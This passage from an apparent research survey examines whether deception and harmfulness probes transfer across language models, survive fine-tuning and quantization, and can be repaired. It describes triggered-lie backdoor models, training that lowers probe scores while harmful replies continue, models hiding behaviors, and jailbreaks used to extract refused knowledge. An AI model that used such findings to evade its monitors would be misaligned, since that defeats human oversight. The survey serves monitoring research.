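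Nyoma changed the lie format to address this concern. He trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and vice versa. He first reports that 16 of the 18 transfers between games were statistically significant, but later says that all but one were. Either count makes it unlikely that the probes depended on the exact wording of one template. But both games instruct the model to say something false, so a probe that detects such an instruction would also pass this test.

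Prompt length was another cue, because the lie prompts were longer. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to match the lengths, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 persisted, but transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. He attributes this to Phi-3's unusual sensitivity to the filler. Padding increased the distance between its codes for honest answers and lies to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. He could not tell whether the original transfer had relied on length or the padding had disrupted Phi-3's activations, so he calls the result for that model unresolved.

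An AUROC near 0 gives some support to his explanation. If the probe had relied only on length, matching the lengths should have brought the AUROC to about 0.5. Instead, the probe gave nearly every padded honest prompt a higher "lie" score than the lies, so the filler must have raised the score more than the instruction to lie did. Length may not be the cause, then, but the result still counts against the probe, since meaningless text could outweigh whatever it had learned about deception.

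Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen by adding the direction that separates lies from honest answers to its activations while it answered honestly. None of the eight attempts produced a plausible lie. Some outputs read like fragments of fiction, such as "Harmony" where the correct answer was Mercury. One might expect this if the direction represents a fiction game, but almost any vector can garble a model's output if it is large enough.

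A second detector in *Rift* avoids the coordinate problem by reducing the activations to one number. This number, residual rank, is the share of the activations' singular values left after removing the eight largest, so it is higher when the activations spread over many directions. Role-play lies scored higher than honest answers on every fact tested in three models. To check that wrong answers alone did not explain the difference, Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to lie after a trigger word and another to give the same wrong answers without one. In the smaller version of GPT-2, residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the untriggered wrong answers, and 0.076 for honest answers without the trigger. Only the high-scoring condition included the trigger word, so the trigger rather than the lie may have raised the score.

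### When word counts do as well as a probe

If a probe relies on a cue that is visible in the text, a classifier given only the words should find it too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared the two methods on harmful requests rather than deception. Probes trained separately on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually more than 95%.

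Similar scores alone don't prove that the probes relied on the same words. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o paraphrased these versions into other forms, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

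The probes also missed harmful requests. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from its training datasets but caught less than 1% of harmful requests in two other collections. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could recognize harm, but the probes had learned an easier distinction, because the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data came from separate collections.

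Wang and colleagues did not move probes between models, but the failures they found matter for transfer because they were so similar across model families. If every model represents the form of a request, and every probe learns to detect that form, a successful transfer between two of these models on the original datasets would be very little evidence that the probe detects harm.

Bakker and Louizos report a milder example, in which changing the dataset lowered the AUROC of their anchored probes for Llama Guard's safety labels more than changing the model did. Calibrated transfer to another model lowered the average only to 0.850. The average was 0.779 when the safety dataset changed but the model stayed the same, and 0.724 when both changed.

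Text-only baselines do not always come so close, and the gap depends on the property:

- For sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that activation probes beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama.
- For toxic language, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.952 for a probe transferred to another model without new labels. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500.
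- For sentiment, the same study found that transferred probes beat word frequencies by 13 percentage points.

The last result is good evidence that a transferred probe can detect more than vocabulary. But a word-frequency classifier largely ignores word order and context, so a probe that beats it could still be relying on other cues in the text. A language model fine-tuned on only the text would be a stricter baseline. The next section covers a text-only baseline that Tsatsos ran for harmful requests.

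### Judging text that another model wrote

A detector can also work across models without access to the activations of the model it is checking. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had Claude check each entity in a model's answer by web search, then trained a probe to predict the resulting labels from that model's activations. To improve accuracy, they also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

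The test used five models from four families, each with its own probe. Each model read the answers that the other four had written, and its probe was applied to its own activations as it read. AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The probes had no access to the writing model's activations, so most of the information they used must have been available to any competent reader.

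Larger models made better detectors whichever model wrote the text, probably because they store more facts, though Obeso and colleagues caution that the larger models' probes also had more trainable parameters. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, perhaps because a large model gives correct details that a smaller one cannot confirm. Errors in the labels also limit how precisely the scores can be interpreted. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

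A detector in one model can identify hallucinations in text written by another, but this doesn't mean it can detect lies the same way. A reader who knows the literature can spot an invented citation without knowing whether the writer believed it was real. Whether the citation is a lie depends on what the writer represented as true, and a different model's activations contain no direct record of that. The *AgentDecept* probe also judged transcripts that another model had written. Its high AUROC shows that a reader can recognize many falsified transcripts, but a reader would miss falsification that an agent hid well enough to leave no trace in the text.

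### Prompts on which two models behave differently

Researchers can find out what a transferred detector has learned by testing it on prompts that lead one model to lie and the other to answer honestly. Suppose they give two models the same 1,000 prompts, the models behave alike on 900 of them, and two detectors are applied to the second model. The first detector has learned which prompts make the first model lie, so it repeats the first model's labels. The second responds to what the second model is doing, but makes mistakes on a fifth of all prompts.

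| Detector | Correct on the 900 shared prompts | Correct on the 100 others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first model's labels | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Responds to the second model's behavior | 720 | 80 | 80% |

The detector that ignores the second model has the highest overall score, but it is wrong on all 100 prompts where the second model's own behavior matters. A researcher who reported only the overall score would choose the wrong detector.

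AUROC makes the test easy to read. On the 100 prompts, each model lies exactly where the other is honest, so for any set of scores

AUROC for the second model's lies = 1 − AUROC for the first model's lies

A detector that responds only to the prompt will have an AUROC below 0.5 on the second model, and one that tracks whether the second model is lying will have an AUROC above 0.5. The set must include some prompts on which only the first model lies and some on which only the second does, because AUROC can't be calculated without both lies and honest answers from the model being tested.

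Both models in such a test must know the true answer, or the test will mix lies with mistakes. A detector that reads activations after the reply might succeed just by recognizing false statements, since one model has written a falsehood and the other the truth. Reading the activations at the end of the prompt, before either model has answered, avoids this. Another option is to use questions on which one model lies by giving the same false answer that the other gives sincerely. The words are then identical, and only the lie should count as deception.

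Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows within single models that a probe can mislead badly when two possible labels always match in its training data. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival. A probe trained only on ally prompts could be detecting either one, and Jayabahu calls this complete match in the training data "perfect aliasing".

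After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally prompts to detect the true bit had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts at the final layer. The activations still contained the information despite this failure, since a probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on them. The second probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled examples from rival prompts, and it may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

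The same argument applies to probes trained on pairs of instructions, such as the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Let h be the share of answers on which the model lies when told to be honest, and d the share when told to deceive. If both instructions occur equally often and every prompt calls for either a lie or the truth, the label "told to deceive" matches the label "lied" on a share of examples equal to

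½ [(1 − h) + d]

If the model always obeys, h is 0, d is 1 and the share is 1. No test on such data can distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the large effect of instruction wording as a sign that these probes detect intent. To check what the probes do when a model disobeys, Jayabahu compared trials on which the model lied with trials on which it did not, all under an instruction to deceive. Only two of five tests had enough trials of both kinds, and they gave AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080. These results are too few to refute the interpretation, but they don't support it.

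*Rift* has this limitation, because all its lies come from instructions to lie and all its honest answers come from plain questions. Its bluffing experiment, however, suggests that suitable test cases exist. Qwen2.5-7B knew the answer and lied on 24 of 35 facts, and Phi-3 did so on 11. Nyoma analysed only those cases. If both models saw the same 35 facts, at least 13 qualified for Qwen but not for Phi-3. Phi-3 may not have known some of those answers, but any cases where it knew the answer and told the truth despite the instruction to lie would be ideal for testing a transferred probe.

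Researchers have come closer to the full test with probes for correctness, where question difficulty is an obvious shared cue. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examined a probe that predicts from the first few tokens of a reasoning model's work whether its answer will be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across many problems but no better than chance among repeated attempts at the same problem. Two models that find the same problems hard could share such a probe even if it detected nothing about how a particular attempt was going. However, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found some signal within individual questions on a logic task. Across questions, a model fine-tuned to read only the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

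*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. Without seeing the answers, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success. Each model therefore seems to have had little information about its own success that the other lacked.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, show why that conclusion may be premature. They predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would each answer a question correctly, using either the model's own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, another model's activations usually worked just as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so anything that predicted one model's success tended to predict another's.

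Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On all three factual datasets, each model's own activations now worked better than the best alternative. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. There was no advantage in mathematics, which suggests that difficulty there depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorized. The factual samples were reasonably large, with each pair of models disagreeing on roughly 1,600 to 2,300 questions in a 10,000-question trivia set, but one mathematics set had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair.

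All the probes in this experiment did much worse on the disagreements than on the full sets, probably because models tend to disagree on borderline questions. Anyone repeating the experiment with lies should therefore compare a transferred detector with the second model's own probe on the same prompts, rather than with its usual score. Ashuach and colleagues trained each probe on labels from the model whose success they wanted to predict. A frozen lie detector would face a harder test because it has only the first model's labels.

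### When a shared cue is good enough

Supporters of transferred detectors can reply that a cue may be useful even if it isn't deception. Lee and colleagues compare this to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone rather than pregnancy. The test works very well in the general population but badly among patients with certain cancers or other conditions that raise the same hormone. A detector for selfish motives or instructions to deceive could be just as useful wherever most answers with the cue are lies and most answers without it are honest.

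This defence works best for a monitor that selects answers for closer review. If people mainly get models to lie by telling them to play deceptive characters, a probe that detects such instructions will catch many lies in many models. It will also flag harmless answers, such as dialogue between con artists written for a novelist, but a reviewer can dismiss those quickly.

A detector that responds to the instruction to lie works less well on the lies that most worry safety researchers. A model that deceives for reasons of its own may do so after an ordinary prompt, with no such instruction, and the detector will then give the lie a low score. Its excellent results on instructed lies in several model families would not reveal this weakness. A brain-scan classifier that responds to selfish motives can make the opposite error and lead to a false accusation against an honest person who has such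 a motive.

If the cue is visible in the text, there is also less reason to use activations. A text classifier that detects the cue equally well can monitor any model without anchors, coordinate maps or access to the model's internals. A transferred probe is worth the extra work only when it catches lies that a good reader of the same text would miss.

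## Whether fine-tuning and new versions erase the signal or only move it

Developers often change a model after someone has trained a probe on it. They may compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tune it for a customer, or replace it with a successor built from the same base model. Activation vectors usually keep the same number of dimensions through such changes, so the old probe can still score every answer, but the scores may no longer track what they used to. A frozen probe that has lost accuracy because the model changed is called a stale probe.

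How to fix a probe that has become unreliable after a model update depends on how the update changed the activations. Lies and honest answers can be pictured as two clouds of points, with the probe's threshold as a boundary between them.

| What the update does to the clouds | Frozen probe's AUROC | Old threshold | New linear probe trained on the updated model | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
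| Shifts both by the same amount | Unchanged | Wrong | Works | Reset the threshold |
| Turns the direction that separates them | Falls | Probably wrong | Works | Fit a coordinate map |
| Merges them | About 0.5 | Wrong | Fails | None for a linear probe at that layer |

An update that shifts or turns the clouds of activations only moves the signal, while one that merges them erases it, at least in a form that a linear probe can use. The two main studies seem to reach different conclusions about how often frozen probes fail, and neither included a probe for deception.

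### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Each probe predicted one of four properties of a prompt:

- whether it is harmful
- whether it contains personal information
- whether the situation it describes has high stakes (Duan wrote these prompts from templates)
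- whether it is a truly unsafe request or a safe one that resembles it, using a prompt set called XSTest (Duan's "refusal-compliance" monitor)

Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Six used LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. Duan used one adapter for general instruction following, one for safe refusals and one for removing personal information from text, and tested each in two forms, as an add-on and merged permanently into the weights. The twelfth update, QLoRA, put a safety adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

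Duan read the activations at six layers and trained five probes per layer on different subsamples of the data. Each combination of model, property, update, layer and probe was one test cell. Three kinds of quantized model did not exist for Gemma, so Duan tested 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells. A large drop was a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe counted as unusable if its AUROC after the update was below 0.70.

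| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

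Quantization caused large drops in about 2% of its 840 cells. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantization to keep a model's outputs the same, which seems to keep its activations nearly the same too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) supports the claim about quantization. Averaged over 16 models, its three measures of change in activation geometry ranged from 1.4% to 5.3% under 8-bit quantization and from 4.2% to 9.7% under 4-bit. With LoRA adapters, the change grew with the adapter's size, from almost nothing for the smallest to 8.8–15.3% for the largest.

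The closest evidence on quantization and deception comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), in which a lie detector oversaw the training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rate of undetected deception was the same, within error, with and without 4-bit quantization. This result describes the outcome of training, so it doesn't show how well a frozen probe works after its model is quantized.

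Duan's 2,520 cells amount to far fewer independent tests. Each adapter degraded almost exactly the same cells whether merged or not, so the merged results largely repeat the unmerged ones. The five probes in each set were also trained on overlapping samples of the same prompts. The fine-tuning results therefore rest on four adapters for each of two models. This is enough to show that quantization and fine-tuning have clearly different effects in these models, but not to predict the failure rate in another one. The finding that QLoRA does the most damage is less certain, because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters.

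How often large drops occurred depended heavily on the property being monitored. Across all twelve updates, 57.1% of cells for personal information had large drops, as did 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for the XSTest monitor. A third of all cells are from quantization, which did almost no harm, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher, at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for XSTest.

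Some of this spread comes from the definition of a large drop. The XSTest probes started with a median AUROC of 0.993 and the personal-information probes with 0.848. By the round-cloud formula used earlier, a probe at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, but a probe at 0.848 only 19%.

AUROC also understates the damage at strict thresholds. For high-stakes prompts, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median drop in the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate was about 12 percentage points. Deception probes usually read the model's reply, and an update may degrade them more than probes that read the prompt. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the reply and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

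### Retraining and repair without labels

Duan's follow-up tests suggest that fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal. In 42 cells, a new probe trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair kept the old probe and needed no labels. It uses a coordinate map, as model stitching does, but between two versions of one model:

1. Collect a set of prompts, which nobody has to label.
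2. Run each prompt x through both versions and record its activations at the layer that the probe reads, φ_old(x) and φ_new(x).
3. Find a matrix A that brings Aφ_new(x) close to φ_old(x) across all the prompts.
4. To judge a new input, compute its activation in the new version, multiply it by A, and apply the old probe h. The score is h(Aφ_new(x)).

Fitting the map A requires both versions of the model, because each old activation is the target for the new activation of the same prompt. A developer can meet this requirement easily, and could retire the old model after saving its activations for a fixed set of prompts. An outside auditor who receives only the new version cannot fit the map. Duan also fitted a separate map for every model, update and layer.

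Of the 216 cells tested, 105 had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and the map repaired the other 111. Duan used a lenient standard for success, which was recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70, but typical recovery was nearly complete. For personal information, the updates lowered AUROC from 0.855 by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing the activations correctly.

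The map is better evidence than the retrained probes that the signal moved. A new probe is trained on labels, so it could score well by using a different cue from the old probe's. The map is fitted without the labels, so it has no way to find a new cue that happens to predict them.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before testing them, using features such as the type of update, the layer and the spread of the old model's activations. For a family of updates missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a model missing from its training data, the predictor was hardly better than the table (0.67 compared with 0.64). Such predictions could help someone decide which probes to check first, but wouldn't remove the need to check them.

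### Larger updates that did less damage

Tsatsos tested heavier updates and found much smaller losses. He took four base models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by distillation, in this case by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek's stronger model, R1.

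He trained each probe on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, so a question about killing a computer process has a counterpart about killing a person. For each test, he held out a whole type of safe prompt along with its unsafe counterpart.

| Base model | Successor | Turn of the safety direction | Probe on base model | Same probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
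|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
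| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

Part of the explanation is that all eight successors separated safe from unsafe prompts better than their base models did. The frozen probe scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than a probe trained on the successor itself. The update therefore weakened the old probe somewhat, but the clearer signal in the successor offset the loss.

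The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts can also turn without changing the gap between a probe's average scores on the two groups. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), so it reads only the first number of a two-number activation, and the average unsafe prompt differs from the average safe one by (3, 0) in the base model and by (3, 1.73) in the successor. The direction has turned by 30°, but the gap is still 3 because only the second number changed. If the difference had kept its length while turning, it would be (2.60, 1.50), and the gap would have shrunk to 2.60.

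Tsatsos found signs of this in the distilled models. The frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to the successor's own probe, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the cosine formula. This is only suggestive, because there were four model families and the error margins were wide. The chat models showed no consistent pattern. Distillation also turned 38 control directions by comparable amounts, so the turn was not specific to safety. He built these directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

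A preliminary run included four models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because they differed too little from their bases to test whether a probe still works on a changed model.

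### Text cues and failed thresholds

A probe may perform as well after an update as before and still perform poorly, so Tsatsos also trained text-only baselines. The best baseline, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes on the base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so their performance doesn't depend only on alarming words.

He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a prompt set by different authors, using 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The frozen probes again worked about as well after the change of model, with AUROC changing by −0.015 to +0.053. But they scored lower on every model than they had on the earlier prompts. On the base models, their AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only baseline. The probe for Llama beat that baseline by only 0.03.

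Thresholds did not carry over to the new prompts. Even on the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Separately, changing the model increased false alarms. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, so this increase looks like the shift in the first row of the opening table, and monitoring AUROC alone would not have detected it.

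### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Duan and Tsatsos both used XSTest, and their results on it mostly agree, since Duan's XSTest monitor was the most stable of the four monitors. Duan's high failure rates came mainly from personal information, which Tsatsos did not test, and from harmfulness, which Duan measured on prompts outside XSTest.

The updates also differed in how much they damaged the probes, but heavier training did not do more damage. Distillation on 800,000 examples is a much larger intervention than a small adapter, yet the probes survived it better. It may matter more whether the training concerns the property that the probe detects. Among Duan's adapters, the one that taught the models to remove personal information degraded the probes for personal information the most. But the safety adapter left the XSTest monitor comparatively stable, so retraining a behavior does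 not always break the probe for it.

Duan also read activations at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the reply begins. Fine-tuning for chat mainly changes how a model replies, so it may alter the activations at this token more than those at the words of the prompt. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of text without chat formatting. Neither tested how much the format matters.

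The choice of layer probably explains less. Duan counted all six layers equally, while Tsatsos used whichever layer best separated the training prompts. But when Tsatsos applied a simpler probe at every layer of every successor, the largest loss was only 0.030.

Finally, averages can hide the failures that Duan counted. With the layer fixed, the frozen Llama probe lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but it lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy, both of which Duan would count as large drops. Running both procedures on the same models would show how much each of these differences contributes.

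### Information that a model stops stating

A related question is whether information remains in the activations after training stops a model from stating it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They were interested only in what the model would say, regardless of whether it was true.

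They gave a base model the neutral sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained a linear probe to predict the number the base model gave when asked directly. They then applied the frozen probe to the chat version. To check the probe's predictions, they used jailbreak prompts, which get a model to answer despite its training to refuse.

For many attributes in Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Yi-6B, the base model's probe predicted the chat version's hidden answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat version. It did worse for political figures and invented names, although in many of these failed cases the chat version's own probe was poor too. Refusal training had therefore often left the information in place, encoded in nearly the same way. A model that conceals what it knows might keep a similar trace, although declining to answer is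 different from lying. The comparison used correlation, which, like AUROC, can't detect a constant shift in all the predictions.

### When the inputs change

People may use a new version for longer documents or new kinds of work. A probe can then fail even if the activations for the old prompts have not changed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers their work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They kept the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed and varied the inputs.

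A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attack prompts but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Ten alarming tokens among 900,000 ordinary ones hardly affect the mean. Kramár and colleagues instead used a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed just 3.0% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

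The Goldowsky-Dill deception probe also averages over tokens, so it may miss a brief lie in a long transcript. Duan's map would not fix this, because the problem is how the probe combines its scores. Probes from this work now run on Gemini for users, but the experiments do not show whether a probe fitted to one Gemini version works on the next.

### Training a model against its own probe

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's activations but does not optimize against the probe. But if developers use the probe's score as a training signal, training favors any change that lowers the score, even if the model's behavior does not improve. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on harmfulness, in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that do not refuse harmful requests, and on dishonesty, in Qwen3-14B.

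At each step the model writes replies, and the probe scores every token. In the simplest case, with a single probe, a token with score z adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + z)

where a positive z means "harmful" or "dishonest". The penalty disappears once z falls to −1 or below. A second penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

With a frozen harmfulness probe, the penalty fell to zero but the replies stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still separable, so a new threshold might have restored much of the probe's usefulness.

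In other runs, the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, using the same labelled replies. During training, the harmfulness probe's direction turned by up to about 90°, and harmful replies became much less common. After a turn that large, the original weights would have worked poorly on the trained model. But new linear probes still separated harmful from harmless replies about as well as before training.

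The dishonesty runs also used refitted probes. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after training with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. New linear probes still detected instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the training step with the best honesty score, based on only 100 prompts. New probes were also much weaker on MASK's own lies, which are told under pressure, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72. The AUROC was only 0.73 before training, so training barely weakened a signal that was already weak, at least for a probe trained on instructed lies.

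For monitoring, it matters whether a lie detector still works without refitting after a model has been trained against it. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on 13 models fine-tuned to hide a behavior. They did not train any of these models against the detectors, but they call doing so an important next step.

### Why honesty training might behave differently

Most of the properties that Duan and Tsatsos tested are properties of the prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, so the labels stay correct after any model update. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which fine-tuning can change. If a model is trained to call the sky green, that answer stops being a lie once the model represents the sky as green. A fall in a deception probe's score could therefore mean that the probe no longer works on the updated model or that it is working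 correctly.

The same difference could undermine repair without labels. If the old version answers some prompts honestly and the new version lies, fitting A on activations from those answers would map the new version's lies to the old version's honest answers. The old probe would then classify the lies as honest. Giving both versions the same prewritten text would reduce this risk, as would leaving out topics on which their behavior has diverged. But a map fitted only where the versions behave alike might handle the new lies badly. Duan's 111 successful repairs do not address this problem, because they concern properties that the update left unchanged.

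Retraining a probe requires labelled lies from the new version, and it can also give misleading results. Jayabahu compared frozen and retrained probes in the ally-and-rival game from the previous section, using 14 system prompts and one unchanged copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Both kinds of probe were trained to detect the true bit on ally prompts only, then tested on rival prompts. Probes retrained for each system prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one system prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out ally prompts. Because the model's weights never changed, training could not have erased the signal. A researcher who compared two versions of a model using only retrained probes might mistake such a difference for a lost signal.

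Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can badly disrupt probes like these. Jayabahu cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes. Results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.261. As in Jayabahu's own game, a score below chance does not show that the information is gone.

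*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) can separate several of these possibilities. Its test models include a fine-tuned model that has information about the user's gender but denies having it. The study applies deception directions built without the fine-tuning adapter to this model's activations, and also rebuilds the directions with the adapter in place. As a control, it runs the same transcripts through the original model. If the original directions fail where the rebuilt ones work, the signal has probably moved. If a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it must be responding to something in that model beyond the text itself.

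## Whether a detector follows one model across personas and kinds of lie

A language model can answer as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a medieval physician in the next, with the same weights. Its activations keep the same coordinates, so a frozen probe needs no anchors or coordinate map. But the relation between what the model writes and what it represents as true may change with the persona. A new kind of lie raises a similar problem, since a probe fitted to false statements about geography may later have to detect when a model hides an illegal trade or fails a test on purpose.

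### A new person or the same person in another mood

Suppose a prompt tells a model to be a flat-earther, and the model writes that the Earth is flat. If the persona is like a new person whose beliefs have replaced the assistant's, the statement is sincere, and a good deception probe should give it a low score. If the persona is more like the same person in another mood, the model still represents the Earth as round. A probe that compares statements with what the model represents as true should then flag the answer, though its threshold may need to be reset.

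*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to think that personas matter. Text on the internet comes from many sources, and the reliable ones may share features such as a formal style. A model trained to predict this text could learn to infer what kind of source is speaking and continue in the same way. Two results supported this idea. A probe on the Alpaca model could predict from a question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. Fine-tuning on truthful answers also raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%.

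Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on arithmetic written by four invented agents. In one version, two agents were usually right about every operation and two were usually wrong. A probe could then predict whether the model's next answer would be right, even for operations left out of the probe's training. Prediction was harder when each agent was right about different operations, so that no group was truthful in general. If large models work this way, a probe might detect the kind of speaker rather than the truth of a sentence. Such a probe would fail when a usually unreliable speaker says something true.

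In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained probes on one persona and tested them on another. They fine-tuned eight base models on twelve tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. On the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Probes trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two match on those prompts and differ on Bob's.

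To find out which the probes had learned, Mallen and colleagues scored them on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, and calculated

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

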